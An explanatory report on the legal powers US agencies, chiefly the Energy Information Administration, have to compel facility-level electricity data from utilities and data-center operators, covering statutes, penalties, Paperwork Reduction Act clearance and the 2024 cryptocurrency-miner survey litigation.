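# Legal authority to compel facility-level electricity data from utilities and data-center operators in the United States

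## What facility-level electricity data is and who holds it

Facility-level electricity data shows how much power a single identified data center or campus draws, how much energy it uses in a year, and where that electricity comes from. National estimates are easy to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of national electricity consumption. Individual sites are metered too, but utilities, data-center operators and their tenants keep those figures in private records. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, stated in a notice of 27 November 2026 that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy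 Survey* (2026).

Grid planners want facility-level electricity data so they can build enough capacity without overbuilding. State regulators want it to decide who pays for new power lines. The data also matters to anyone checking an AI developer's declarations about its computing clusters, because a large cluster cannot run without drawing a correspondingly large amount of power.

A data-center facility can be a room, a building or a campus. A company may run a data center for its own use in a room of an office building. The owner of a colocation center rents space and power to many companies for their machines. "Hyperscale" centers, which industry analysts usually place above 100 megawatts (MW), can fill a group of buildings. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, EIA's proposed definition covers a separate building or clearly marked-off area that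 houses computing equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. It also covers a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. The proposed survey would cover sites with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, meaning the power that a site is built to supply to its computing equipment.

### From the substation to the rack

A large data center takes its electricity from a substation, where transformers lower the voltage from that of the transmission lines. The utility's billing meter is just past the substation, where the utility's equipment ends and the customer's begins. The meter measures the energy used over the month, in megawatt-hours (MWh), and demand, which is the rate of use at a given moment, in megawatts. The highest demand in the month usually affects the bill. Meters for customers of this size generally log use at least hourly, so the utility tends to hold a load profile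 (the rise and fall of the draw through each day) as well as a monthly total.

The utility also has the customer's application for service. Maksimov points out in *Information Is Power* that operators state their peak demand when they apply. This lets the utility size its equipment, but peak demand is a poor guide to the site's hourly electricity use. Utilities also keep records by account and by meter. One campus can have several of each, sometimes in the name of a subsidiary that few outsiders would recognize, so somebody has to match accounts to buildings before the data describe a facility.

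Records of electricity use past the billing meter belong to the operator. Some of the electricity goes to chillers, air handlers and lighting. The rest passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which carries the load through short outages, and then through power distribution units to the server racks. Operators install submeters at different points along this path. ENERGY STAR's *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2011) recommended measuring a site's total energy at the utility handoff and its computing energy at the output of the distribution units, or at least at the output of the UPS. An operator who measures at the UPS counts losses further downstream as computing energy. Engineers at Berkeley Lab (2018), who calculated such figures for their own laboratory's computer rooms, concluded that every center is different and that the job often requires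 extra submeters. It is hardest where a data center shares a building, and perhaps a cooling plant, with offices, because the utility's bill then covers the whole building.

The owner of a colocation center can meter the power it delivers to each tenant's area, but the tenant knows what machines are there and what work they do. For AI, the type of work affects the pattern of demand. Training a model can make a site's demand jump or drop in under a second, Maksimov writes, while answering users' requests draws a lower and steadier load that follows the hours of the day. A company that rents computing from a cloud provider may never see a power reading. So the developer whose model is using the electricity may be neither the utility's customer nor the building's owner, and a legal demand sent to the wrong one of them will produce only part of the information.

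The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, deals mostly with utilities, not their customers. When about 1,500 MW of data-center load dropped off at once in Texas, and on another occasion in the eastern grid, because the sites had switched to backup generation, the operators saw the drop, but the data centers held the equipment settings that produced it. PJM Interconnection, whose grid stretches from the East Coast to Chicago, has begun to narrow this information gap. Since 12 October 2026, utilities in its region have had to enter very large single-site customers in a Large Load Registry, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The threshold is 50 MW, 商傳媒 reports, so the registry does not cover a 30 MW data center.

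Some sites also have a power plant on the customer's side of the utility meter. Its electricity, called behind-the-meter generation, does not pass through that meter. If a campus uses 100 MW and its gas turbines supply 40 MW, the utility records 60 MW. The other 40 MW appears in the plant's output and fuel records. The plant's owner may be a separate company that sells power to the data center.

### What "100 MW" means

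Press releases and permits tend to describe a data center by a single figure in megawatts. A site rated at 100 MW at the utility meter would use 876,000 MWh a year if it ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours. The Congressional Research Service assumes the same continuous operation when it compares 100 MW with the needs of some 80,000 households.

Real sites draw less than their rating most of the time. The load factor is average power over a period divided by the maximum in that period or, as here, by rated capacity. The International Energy Agency assumed 55% in its own illustration of a 100 MW American data center, which gives:

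100 MW × 0.55 × 8,760 hours = 481,800 MWh a year

That is closer to 46,000 households. At a load factor of 80%, the same site would use 700,800 MWh. Calculating consumption from capacity therefore requires the load factor, which is rarely public for a particular site.

The share of this energy that reaches the computers depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. With an example PUE of 1.25, computing would use 385,440 of the 481,800 MWh, an average of 44 MW. Maksimov puts computing equipment at 60 to 95% of a data center's demand, which corresponds to a PUE between about 1.67 and 1.05 and would put computing's use here between roughly 289,000 and 458,000 MWh. PUE measures only overhead, so two sites with the same PUE can get very different amounts of computing out of each megawatt-hour.

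A label such as "100 MW" can also be ambiguous, because it may refer to either IT design capacity or the utility connection. If it refers to IT design capacity, a site with a PUE of 1.25 would draw about 125 MW at the meter when full. Comparing two sources therefore requires knowing which measure each one uses.

### The agencies and the grid operators

EIA, the Department of Energy's statistical agency, runs ten electric power surveys. EIA (2025) described them as covering those who produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity, which excludes data centers that only buy it. EIA may nevertheless have the authority to survey data centers. In a letter urging the agency to do so, Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office cited the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets EIA require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

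The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the electricity. State utility commissions regulate retail sales to final users and approve the rates that most utilities charge. A data center that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, so its contract and bill fall largely under state jurisdiction. On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large customers, but not its registry. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found PJM's rules for cutting off some of these customers intruded on state jurisdiction.

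Grid operators are not government agencies, though they write rules that bind the utilities in their regions. FERC oversees six of them. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the orders about large customers that FERC sent these six in June 2026. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the Texas grid and answers to the state's utility commission.

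### Why public statistics stop short of the facility

EIA collects annual sales figures from distribution utilities on Form EIA-861. Utilities have reported those sales in four broad classes, which are residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. A data center's purchases normally fall under "commercial", along with those of hospitals, shops and offices. On 1 December 2026, Congress voted to extend the form to computing sites.

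If a utility sells 20 million MWh a year to commercial customers, the 100 MW site in the calculation above would make up 2.4% of that. A 2.4% rise in commercial sales the next year could come from a new data center, but it could as easily come from a hot summer or a dozen smaller buildings. A site's consumption is easier to infer when a small utility has one enormous customer, because that customer accounts for most of the class total. Even then, the sales figures omit any electricity the site generates for itself.

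Companies' own reports seldom give electricity use by facility. Most of the largest operators publish one figure for the whole organization, so Amazon's could combine data centers with warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 study by Masanet and colleagues, which found that of thirteen major AI data-center operators, only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately. Even a separate figure combines many sites. Researchers therefore rely on modeling. One Harvard-led estimate, reported in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, put the use of 403 hyperscale centers at about 82 terawatt-hours a year.

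### Asking, compelling and publishing

News reports about data-center surveys often blur the difference between asking for figures, compelling them and publishing them.

Any agency can request this data, within limits. In March 2026, EIA launched pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area, where it had identified 196 companies that operate data centers (EIA 2026). The companies did not have to respond. EIA explained in a 9 April letter to Senator Warren that the clearance for the pilots requires responses to be voluntary (EIA 2026).

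Compelling companies to provide data requires a statute that creates a duty to respond and a penalty for not responding. When EIA tried to survey cryptocurrency miners in 2024, the miners who sued cited civil penalties, then up to $12,937 per violation. A survey can be either mandatory or voluntary. Voltgrid News reports that EIA's November 2026 proposal for an annual data-center survey does not state whether companies would have to respond.

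Collecting facility-level data and publishing it are separate decisions, as in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott directed an audit of data centers' energy and water use, and the grid operator, ERCOT, sent out more than 250 questions and received answers from 95% of the projects covered. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, and only six projects had indicated that they were open to it by 3 December 2026. ERCOT attributed some of the reluctance to concern about revealing exact locations and offered to give the county instead.

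### Four questions to put to any legal power

A reporting requirement could apply to the utility, the data-center operator or the tenant, each of which holds different information. A utility can report on all its large customers, including those that would not disclose data voluntarily, but it knows little about what happens past the billing meter. An operator can supply the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and the output of on-site generators. The tenant may be the only one who knows what the chips are doing. Some proposals cover more than one of these parties. The Clean Cloud Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would collect information from data centers, cryptocurrency miners and the utilities that serve them.

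A federal agency must generally get clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more persons the same questions. This rule covers both voluntary and mandatory questions, so OMB's approval does not by itself oblige anyone to respond. State commissions do not need OMB clearance and follow their own procedures.

Laws differ in what they let an agency do with the answers it collects. Some laws limit the answers to statistical purposes, which means describing groups without identifying their members. An agency under such a law can hold an exact figure for a site and still be unable to use it against the company that runs it. Other laws would allow much more, such as the Clean Cloud Act, which would have the government use the figures it collects to set fees. For someone who wants to check one developer's claims, the rules on use can matter more than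 the quality of the data.

The rules on who else can see facility-level data vary. EIA proposes to publish its survey results only in aggregate, under a 2018 confidentiality statute. A state commission may receive a utility's contract with a data center under a protective order, which limits access to certain parties in the case. In other proceedings, the same contract might be open to a public-records request, and companies know this when they decide how hard to resist handing it over.

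## The Energy Information Administration's power to require answers

EIA's power to require answers comes from two laws that Congress passed in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. At the time, as Maksimov recounts, the federal government relied on figures that energy companies volunteered, and a witness told Congress that nobody could give a credible account of the shortage. Both laws gave the power to the Federal Energy Administration. In 1977 Congress moved that agency's functions to the new Department of Energy and created EIA within it. The 1977 law now also lists surveys that EIA must run.

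### Section 13: energy suppliers and "major" consumers

EIA cites section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act (15 U.S.C. § 772) on most of its mandatory forms. The section applies to people and companies that own or operate facilities or business premises and are engaged in "any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". They must provide the reports, records and other data that EIA's Administrator prescribes by regulation or order, if the data serve the Administrator's functions under the Act. The Administrator can also order a single company or a whole class of companies to answer a survey in writing, and can require the answers to be under oath.

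An electric utility of any size is in the business of energy supply, so EIA can question it about its data-center customers without first deciding whether any of them is a major consumer. A data center that runs its own gas turbines arguably supplies energy too, especially if it sells some of the output.

Tenants are harder to compel to provide data because the general duty to provide it falls on those who own or operate premises, and a company that rents computing from a cloud provider may do neither. The power to send orders covers any person engaged in major energy consumption, whether or not they own or operate premises. But a developer training a model in someone else's building could argue that the building's operator consumes the electricity.

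EIA may inspect business premises at reasonable times, question people and copy the records behind a reported figure. At a data center, those would include the submeter logs the operator used to calculate its PUE. EIA may also subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can order compliance and punish continued refusal as contempt. EIA can also require companies subject to its orders to keep the records it needs to check compliance, which is useful because operators might not otherwise keep submeter readings for long.

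### Section 11: a written order to any person

Section 11 of the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 796*) lets EIA require reports by rule only from companies that produce, process or refine energy, transport it by pipeline, or distribute it other than at retail. This excludes data centers and, at least for their retail business, the local utilities that supply them.

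The same section, however, lets EIA send a written order to "any person", without the qualifier "major", requiring answers to questions or requests for reports. The definition of energy information includes consumption "wherever carried on", along with prices, costs, capital investment and corporate structure. A "person" can be a company that does business in the United States through others it controls, so EIA could address an order to a parent company as well as to the subsidiary named on the utility account. EIA's authority to ask how many AI chips a site holds is less certain, because it would have to show that the answer is directly related to energy.

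A company could object that an annual survey of every data center exceeds this power. It could argue that if EIA can demand regular reports from anyone by order, Congress had little reason to limit reports by rule to energy companies in section 13. EIA could answer that the section 13 limit does not apply to this power, because the section granting it expressly allows "general" orders and requests for reports and makes its powers independent of EIA's other authority. The wording favors EIA, but the objection would be stronger against a yearly questionnaire sent to thousands of sites than against an order to a few named operators about their current consumption.

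Section 11 began as an emergency measure, but it has not lapsed. Congress originally set it to expire in June 1975, extended it to the end of 1979, and then removed the expiry date in 1978.

Section 11 also provides for subpoenas and inspections. Its right of entry is narrower than section 13's, because EIA can use it only to verify information it has already requested or obtained. An inspector must present credentials and a written notice.

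### Section 205: surveys that Congress ordered

Section 205 of the Department of Energy Organization Act directs EIA to survey energy use in manufacturing, homes and commercial buildings at least once every four years, according to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 42, §7135*. It also requires major energy companies to file financial reports at least yearly. Data centers usually count as commercial customers, so EIA must already study a sector that includes them. In 2021 Congress directed EIA to expand all three surveys to show more about what people use energy for (U.S. Code, *Title 42, §18773*).

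An instruction to conduct a survey does not by itself oblige anyone to answer it. The Census Bureau's *About Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey* cites both section 13 and section 205 as the basis for requiring responses to that survey, which is conducted every four years. EIA would likewise have to rely on the 1974 acts for subpoenas, inspections and penalties in a survey of data centers.

### Energy users that already have to answer

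The closest precedent for a data-center survey is Form EIA-3, a mandatory quarterly survey of factories, commercial sites and institutions that use more than 1,000 short tons of coal a year. Respondents report how much coal they received, used and kept in stock, and what they paid for it. EIA's list of survey forms cites only section 13(b), the general duty to provide data, as authority for the survey. EIA has therefore treated a site such as a university with a coal-fired heating plant as a major energy consumer, without a specific instruction from Congress to survey coal users.

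The threshold is low. A short ton of coal contains very roughly 20 million British thermal units of heat, so 1,000 tons contain about 5,900 MWh of heat. A 1 MW data center with the 55% load factor used earlier would use 4,818 MWh of electricity a year. A power plant that converts a third of its coal's heat into electricity would burn nearly 2,500 tons to supply it.

In May 2026, EIA proposed Form EIA-847, an annual survey of manufacturers' energy use (Federal Register, 2026). It would put about 60 questions to 4,500 establishments, and EIA estimated that responding would take 8,484 hours in total, or a little under two hours each. The Census Bureau's *About Annual Manufacturing Energy Consumption Survey* lists response as mandatory, with the first collection due to begin in fall 2026 for energy used in 2025.

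The manufacturing surveys are a weaker precedent than the coal survey, because Congress specifically ordered EIA to survey manufacturers. But EIA itself decided to collect data in the years between the four-yearly surveys. The manufacturing surveys also show that EIA applies section 13 to companies that make products other than energy. That weakens the argument that section 13 doesn't cover data centers because their business is computing and they merely use electricity.

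Some EIA surveys under section 13 are voluntary. EIA cited section 13(b) for a pilot survey of utility disconnections but made response voluntary. In its household energy survey, residents may decline, but their energy suppliers must provide the billing data. A data-center operator therefore cannot determine from the legal citation on a form whether it has to answer.

### Does a data center engage in "major energy consumption"?

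Section 13 does not define the phrase. The neighboring section of the Act uses it to describe companies whose records Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office, may request, but it sets no threshold either.

In a letter dated 25 March 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren argued that the phrase covers data centers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They called EIA's authority "explicit" and asked for mandatory annual reporting of hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices paid, and the energy used by AI servers as distinct from general cloud computing. They did not say how large a data center must be to qualify. Their reading does not bind EIA or a court, so the argument has to rest on the statute's wording.

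EIA's case is very strong for a 500 MW site, which almost any sensible definition of "major" would include. At a 55% load factor, the site would use about 2.4 million MWh a year, which is as much as 230,000 households use and about 1.4% of what all US data centers used in 2023.

A 20 MW site would use about 96,000 MWh a year, as much as some 9,200 households. A challenger could argue that this is too small a share of national consumption to qualify, but EIA would probably win on this point too. Almost no single site would qualify by that standard, so the duty Congress placed on energy consumers would apply to hardly any of them. The coal survey also applies to much smaller users.

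The main dispute is whether a 1 MW data center, the smallest covered by EIA's November 2026 proposal, is a "major" energy consumer. A site that size uses about as much electricity as 460 households. Congress covered "any phase" of energy supply but only "major" consumption, so "major" must exclude some business customers. If it includes a 1 MW data center, it may also include large hotels, hospitals and office towers, most of which people would not ordinarily call major energy consumers.

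EIA could rely on the coal threshold, although a challenger would answer that using a form for a long time cannot expand the agency's authority under the statute. EIA could also cite a clause in section 13 that requires it to avoid overly burdensome reporting for small businesses, but the clause offers little support for the view that a small consumer can count as a major consumer. Congress evidently expected that some small businesses would have to report, but the clause mentions small petroleum distributors first, and those are suppliers, which section 13 covers at any size.

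A better argument for EIA is that the owner or operator of a facility, rather than the facility itself, must engage in major consumption. In the full text of the statute, the phrase describes the persons who own or operate facilities, but the senators' letter shortened the text with ellipses, so the phrase seems to describe the facilities. A cloud company that uses millions of megawatt-hours across its sites would be a major consumer even if one of its buildings were rated at 1 MW, and EIA could ask about that building. The argument does not help with a small firm whose only data center is a 1 MW site, for which EIA would do better to issue a written order under section 11, where consumption need not be major.

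### How a court would judge a demand

Courts usually allow agencies wide discretion in requesting information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency's demand is enforceable if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A request for one year's electricity use at a named address easily passes the last two tests, but a request for "all records concerning AI" might fail them.

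The dispute over 1 MW sites concerns the first test, authority. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to any reasonable agency reading. They can still give weight to an interpretation the agency has held consistently for many years, so the history of the coal survey is useful to EIA. The Administrator has express discretion over which data are "necessary or appropriate", but that discretion concerns what he asks, so a judge could respect it and still conclude that a particular company is not a major consumer.

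Under *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an inspector generally needs a warrant if a business refuses entry, except in certain closely regulated industries. Data centers have no long history of that kind of regulation, so EIA should expect to need a warrant to inspect one without the operator's consent.

### What happens to a company that refuses

Refusing to provide data under section 13 carries the same penalties as violating section 11. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 797* sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation and a fine of up to $5,000 per willful violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised the civil maximum, most recently from $12,937 to $13,273 in the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024). That amount still applied in 2026. OMB canceled that year's adjustment in April because a lapse in government funding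 had left it without the October 2025 price index it needed. The maximum fine for willful violations remains $5,000.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR Part 207*, each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The maximum civil penalty for holding out for a full year is therefore:

365 × $13,273 = $4,844,645

Penalties for refusing an order under section 13 should also accumulate daily, because section 13 adopts the penalties for violating rules and orders under section 11. A company might argue that the daily count does not apply to it, since the regulation covers enforcement of section 11.

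The department can begin by sending a notice of probable violation. The company has 10 days to reply in writing, unless the department grants more time. If it misses the deadline, it concedes the facts and legal conclusions in the notice. The department can then issue a remedial order, which takes effect immediately. The company has 10 days to appeal the order within the department. In urgent cases the department can issue an order without first sending a notice, and the regulation requires it to serve that order by telex or telegram.

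EIA cannot collect a contested penalty on its own. The Department of Energy must refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to go to court. The Department of Energy may settle for a smaller sum. EIA can also ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction ordering a company to answer, and anyone who disobeys the injunction risks contempt of court.

Effective 13 August 2025, EIA removed two sections of this regulation because it considered them unnecessary repetition of the statute. The change left the daily penalties in place. In *Collection of Information Under the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act* (2025), the Department of Energy told critics that violations of the statute could still lead to notices, penalties and appeals.

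It is much less clear how often the government uses these penalties. The department gave no example of a penalty for an unanswered survey when it raised the amount in 2024 or defended the deletions in 2025. EIA usually uses milder methods. It planned follow-up questions for a small number of manufacturers, and in the household survey it gets consumption figures from energy suppliers, so it can obtain them even if a resident refuses to answer. It could similarly ask a data center's utility, though the utility's figures would be less complete.

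An operator spending billions of dollars on a campus may be willing to pay $4.8 million a year to keep its electricity use private. An injunction would be harder to ignore, but EIA would first have to issue a lawful mandatory demand, with OMB's approval where required.

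## Getting a federal survey approved, and how the 2024 cryptocurrency survey failed

An agency gets OMB's approval through the Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995 to limit the time people spend filling in federal forms. EIA's power to question companies comes from the 1974 laws, and the Act sets out what EIA must do before using it. In January 2024, EIA used the Act's faster emergency process to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Within five weeks of OMB's approval, EIA had withdrawn the survey and agreed to destroy the answers.

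### When an agency needs approval

The Act's ten-person threshold applies to identical questions and to identical reporting and recordkeeping duties. "Persons" includes companies and states but generally not federal agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) explains. The Act covers almost every executive agency, including independent regulators such as FERC, but exempts federal criminal investigations and certain intelligence activities. Congress has also occasionally exempted individual surveys by statute.

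Because of the ten-person threshold, EIA could send a written order under section 11 to nine data-center operators without OMB approval. It could not cover the whole industry by sending orders to nine companies at a time, because under OMB's rules the threshold applies to the total number an agency asks within 12 months. But a few companies own most of the largest AI campuses, so nine may be enough for some purposes.

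### The ordinary route

EIA first drafts the questionnaire and estimates its "burden", which is mainly the hours respondents will spend answering it. It then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments for 60 days. It must ask commenters whether it needs the information, whether its burden estimate is accurate, and how it could make the questions clearer or easier to answer.

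After considering the comments, EIA sends the survey and the law that authorizes it to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). EIA also publishes a second notice, and OMB must allow at least 30 days for comments before it decides. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3507, OMB has 60 days to decide, counted from the second notice or from when it receives the survey, whichever is later. It must judge whether EIA needs the information to do its job and whether the information will have practical use.

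OMB can approve the survey, refuse it or require changes, and it must publish its reasons for a refusal or a substantial change. EIA must accept a refusal, but FERC's members can override one by majority vote because the Act gives independent commissions that power. If OMB misses its deadline, the agency can treat the survey as approved and collect answers for up to a year.

When OMB approves a survey, it assigns a control number, which the agency must print on the form. The approval lasts for up to three years. To renew it, the agency must seek comments again and apply at least 60 days before the approval expires. The agency also needs OMB's permission for any substantial change to a form in use, so EIA could not add a question about AI chips to an existing survey on its own.

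The two comment periods take at least 90 days. The second runs during OMB's review of the survey, so the legal waiting periods total 120 days if OMB uses all the time it has. The agency's own work adds to that. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the cryptocurrency survey in court, wrote that the process normally takes several months.

An agency can also put its questions in a regulation, sending them to OMB by the day it publishes the proposed rule. This has a legal advantage because the Act bars courts from reviewing OMB's decision to approve questions in a regulation, though a company could still challenge the regulation itself. EIA could use this route for data centers, since Section 13 lets it demand data by regulation as well as by order.

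### Generic and emergency clearance

Agencies have two quicker routes, which differ from ordinary clearance as follows.

| Route | Test | Public comment | Longest approval | Can answers be mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The agency needs the information, and it has practical use | 60 days, then at least 30 | 3 years | Yes, if another law allows it |
| Generic | A group of similar, low-burden surveys that raise no policy issues | 60 days, then at least 30, for the group as a whole | 3 years | No |
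| Emergency | The agency needs essential information sooner and has a recognized reason not to wait | None before approval | 180 days by statute, 90 by OMB's regulation | Yes, if another law allows it |

OIRA devised generic clearance for agencies that plan several similar surveys but cannot settle the details of each until shortly before they send it. Once OIRA has approved the surveys as a group, the agency submits each questionnaire directly to OIRA, which usually reviews it quickly and without further public comment. The agency cannot compel answers to surveys cleared this way, so EIA made its 2026 data-center pilots voluntary.

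For emergency clearance, the head of the agency must determine that the information is essential to its mission and that the agency needs it before the ordinary waiting periods would end. The head must also give one of three reasons for not following the ordinary steps:

- Following them is reasonably likely to result in public harm.
- An unanticipated event has occurred.
- Following them is reasonably likely to prevent or disrupt the survey, or to make the agency miss a deadline set by a statute or a court.

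OMB's regulation *Emergency processing*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the agency to put its determination in writing and show that it took "all practicable steps" to consult the public and other agencies about reducing the burden. The agency must also announce the emergency request in the Federal Register, unless OMB waives that step.

The statute allows 180 days and OMB's regulation allows 90 because Congress doubled the period in 1996 and OMB had not updated its regulation as of July 2026. An agency can avoid a dispute over which limit applies by planning to finish within 90 days.

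### Ignoring an unapproved survey

Companies can enforce the Act through section 3512, which bars agencies from penalizing anyone for ignoring a survey that lacks a valid control number. It also bars penalties if the agency failed to tell recipients that they need not answer a form without one. This protection overrides other laws, and a company can raise it at any point in an agency proceeding or a court case. The *Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995* defines "penalty" to include court orders as well as fines. Section 3512 should therefore stop EIA from getting an injunction to enforce an unapproved survey or seeking fines of $13,273 a day.

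OMB's regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public protection*, makes an exception for duties that a statute itself imposes, such as filing a tax return. EIA would struggle to fit an ordinary survey into that exception, because section 13 leaves the Administrator to decide what companies must report. The exception would fit better if Congress specified in a law which figures data centers must report each year.

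Section 3512 is much less useful to a company that thinks OMB should not have given a form its control number. The company could refuse to answer and argue that the number is invalid, but if it lost, it could owe penalties for every day it had waited. The cryptocurrency miners faced this risk in February 2024 because OMB had given EIA's survey a number. They sued before the first deadline instead of waiting for EIA to penalize them.

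### The emergency EIA described

Cryptocurrency miners run thousands of computers that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger, and they earn new currency for doing so. In Bitcoin and some other currencies, the computers compete by racing to solve puzzles, which is called proof of work. EIA estimated that this uses up to 2.2% of US electricity.

Joseph DeCarolis, then EIA's Administrator, asked OMB for emergency clearance on 24 January 2024. He based the request, EIA's *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), on the likelihood of public harm. Bitcoin's price had risen roughly 50% in three months, which gave miners a reason to use more electricity, and a cold snap had raised demand across much of the central United States. DeCarolis argued that together these could cause demand peaks that affected the grid and consumers' bills, as had happened in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. Miners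 could also move their equipment quickly to places with cheaper power, which made it harder to plan the grid. EIA had consulted other federal agencies and found no authoritative figures on miners' electricity use.

DeCarolis conceded that EIA could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm" and gave this as a reason to collect data urgently. He had a point, since an agency can hardly measure a risk without data. But the Act requires a reasonable likelihood that following the ordinary steps will cause harm, and not knowing the size of a risk doesn't show that a delay of several months would increase it.

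In its *Supporting Statement* for OMB, EIA cited its earlier emergency fuel surveys. It tracked gasoline prices daily during the 1991 Iraq war and again when prices rose sharply in 1996. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, it checked whether New York had enough fuel. In all three cases, the disruption had already begun, and officials could use the figures while it lasted.

The miners' survey was much slower. EIA planned to collect answers each month until the end of July and publish its findings in the second half of 2024, long after the cold snap. It could have shared answers with other agencies sooner on request, but it described no plan to use them that winter. The publication schedule seriously weakens its case for an emergency.

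### What miners had to report

EIA chose 82 companies and required each to report monthly on the mining facilities it owned or operated, using a 26-page form. For each site, EIA asked how much electricity the company used, what share went to mining, which utility served the site and where the power came from. It also asked for the number and age of the mining machines, their electrical load and their hash rate, which measures how much computing they do. Similar questions about AI chips would be good for checking a declared cluster.

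The answers would have had little protection. EIA promised to keep confidential only contact details and any electricity bills that companies attached, as far as public-records law allowed. It reserved the right to release everything else in a form that identified the company. It mostly planned to publish totals, but said it might publish an individual facility's consumption and location where mining was highly concentrated. The government could also have used the answers for regulation and law enforcement.

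EIA estimated that each monthly response would take half an hour, or 246 hours for all 82 companies over six months. Riot Platforms, one of the miners, reported that its employees had spent more than 40 hours on the first response. If every company had needed 40 hours, the first month would have taken 3,280 hours, about 13 times EIA's estimate for the whole survey. Later responses would presumably have been quicker, but half an hour was hardly realistic for a form of that length.

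OMB received the request on 24 January and approved the survey without changes two days later. It set the approval to expire on 31 July, 189 days after receiving the request. The Act allows at most 180 days, and OMB's own regulation allows at most 90. EIA had asked for only 180 days, so the extra nine appear to have been OMB's mistake.

EIA announced the survey on 31 January and asked for the first answers by 23 February. The miners alleged that the forms began arriving around 9 February, which left them two weeks. EIA had also omitted its standard wording on penalties from the questionnaire that OMB approved. It later asked OMB to let it add that wording, in a request titled *EIA-862* after the form's number.

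EIA had also started the ordinary process. On 9 February it published *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024), a 60-day notice proposing to continue the survey, this time for three years. Comments were due by 9 April, so companies would have had to file at least two monthly reports before the first comment period closed.

### The miners' lawsuit

Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued the Department of Energy, EIA and OMB on 22 February in the federal court in Waco, Texas. Riot mines bitcoin at a large site in Rockdale, which belongs to a subsidiary that did not receive the survey.

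The plaintiffs' main argument was that no emergency existed. In the Texas Blockchain Council's *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024), they pointed out that miners in Texas tend to shut down when the grid is under strain. ERCOT had found that miners and similar customers cut their electricity use during a severe winter storm in 2022, as demand and prices peaked. The plaintiffs also disputed the claim that miners could quickly move elsewhere, noting that Riot had begun building its Rockdale site in 2019 and had only recently finished.

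The plaintiffs also used the government's own timetable against it, citing Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm's statement at an April 2023 Senate hearing that she hoped to begin a mandatory survey of miners "sometime in 2024". They concluded that EIA was responding to political pressure, particularly from Senator Warren, who had pushed Granholm to move faster.

The ERCOT evidence is limited because it comes from one state, where the grid operator runs programs that reward miners for cutting their electricity use, and EIA was trying to learn about miners across the country. The timetable hurt EIA's case more. An agency that has planned a survey for nine months has had time to publish a notice and take comments, and political pressure to act sooner is not one of the Act's three reasons for skipping those steps.

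The complaint also alleged three procedural faults: EIA had not consulted miners before seeking approval, EIA had not published the notice that OMB's emergency regulation requires, and OMB had approved the survey for a longer period than allowed. EIA's own documents supported the consultation claim. EIA told OMB that it had identified trade groups with information on miners' electricity use, but it did not report asking any of them how long the form would take.

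The plaintiffs also argued that section 13 authorized EIA to ask about energy consumption, but not about proprietary details beyond that. They objected in particular to the questions about machines and hash rates, which they feared would let competitors work out how their businesses ran. They did not argue that miners fall outside "major energy consumption".

### What the court found

EIA tried to avoid a court order. On 23 February, the day the first answers were due, DeCarolis promised not to penalize anyone for failing to respond before 25 March and not to share any answers that arrived in the meantime. The court held a hearing the same day and decided that his promise was not enough because it did not bind the other defendants, the threat of penalties would return in a month, and companies would still bear the cost of preparing their answers.

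The court therefore issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly preserves the existing situation until a judge can hear both sides fully. To get one, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that without the order they will suffer harm a court cannot repair later, and that this harm outweighs any harm the order would cause the other side.

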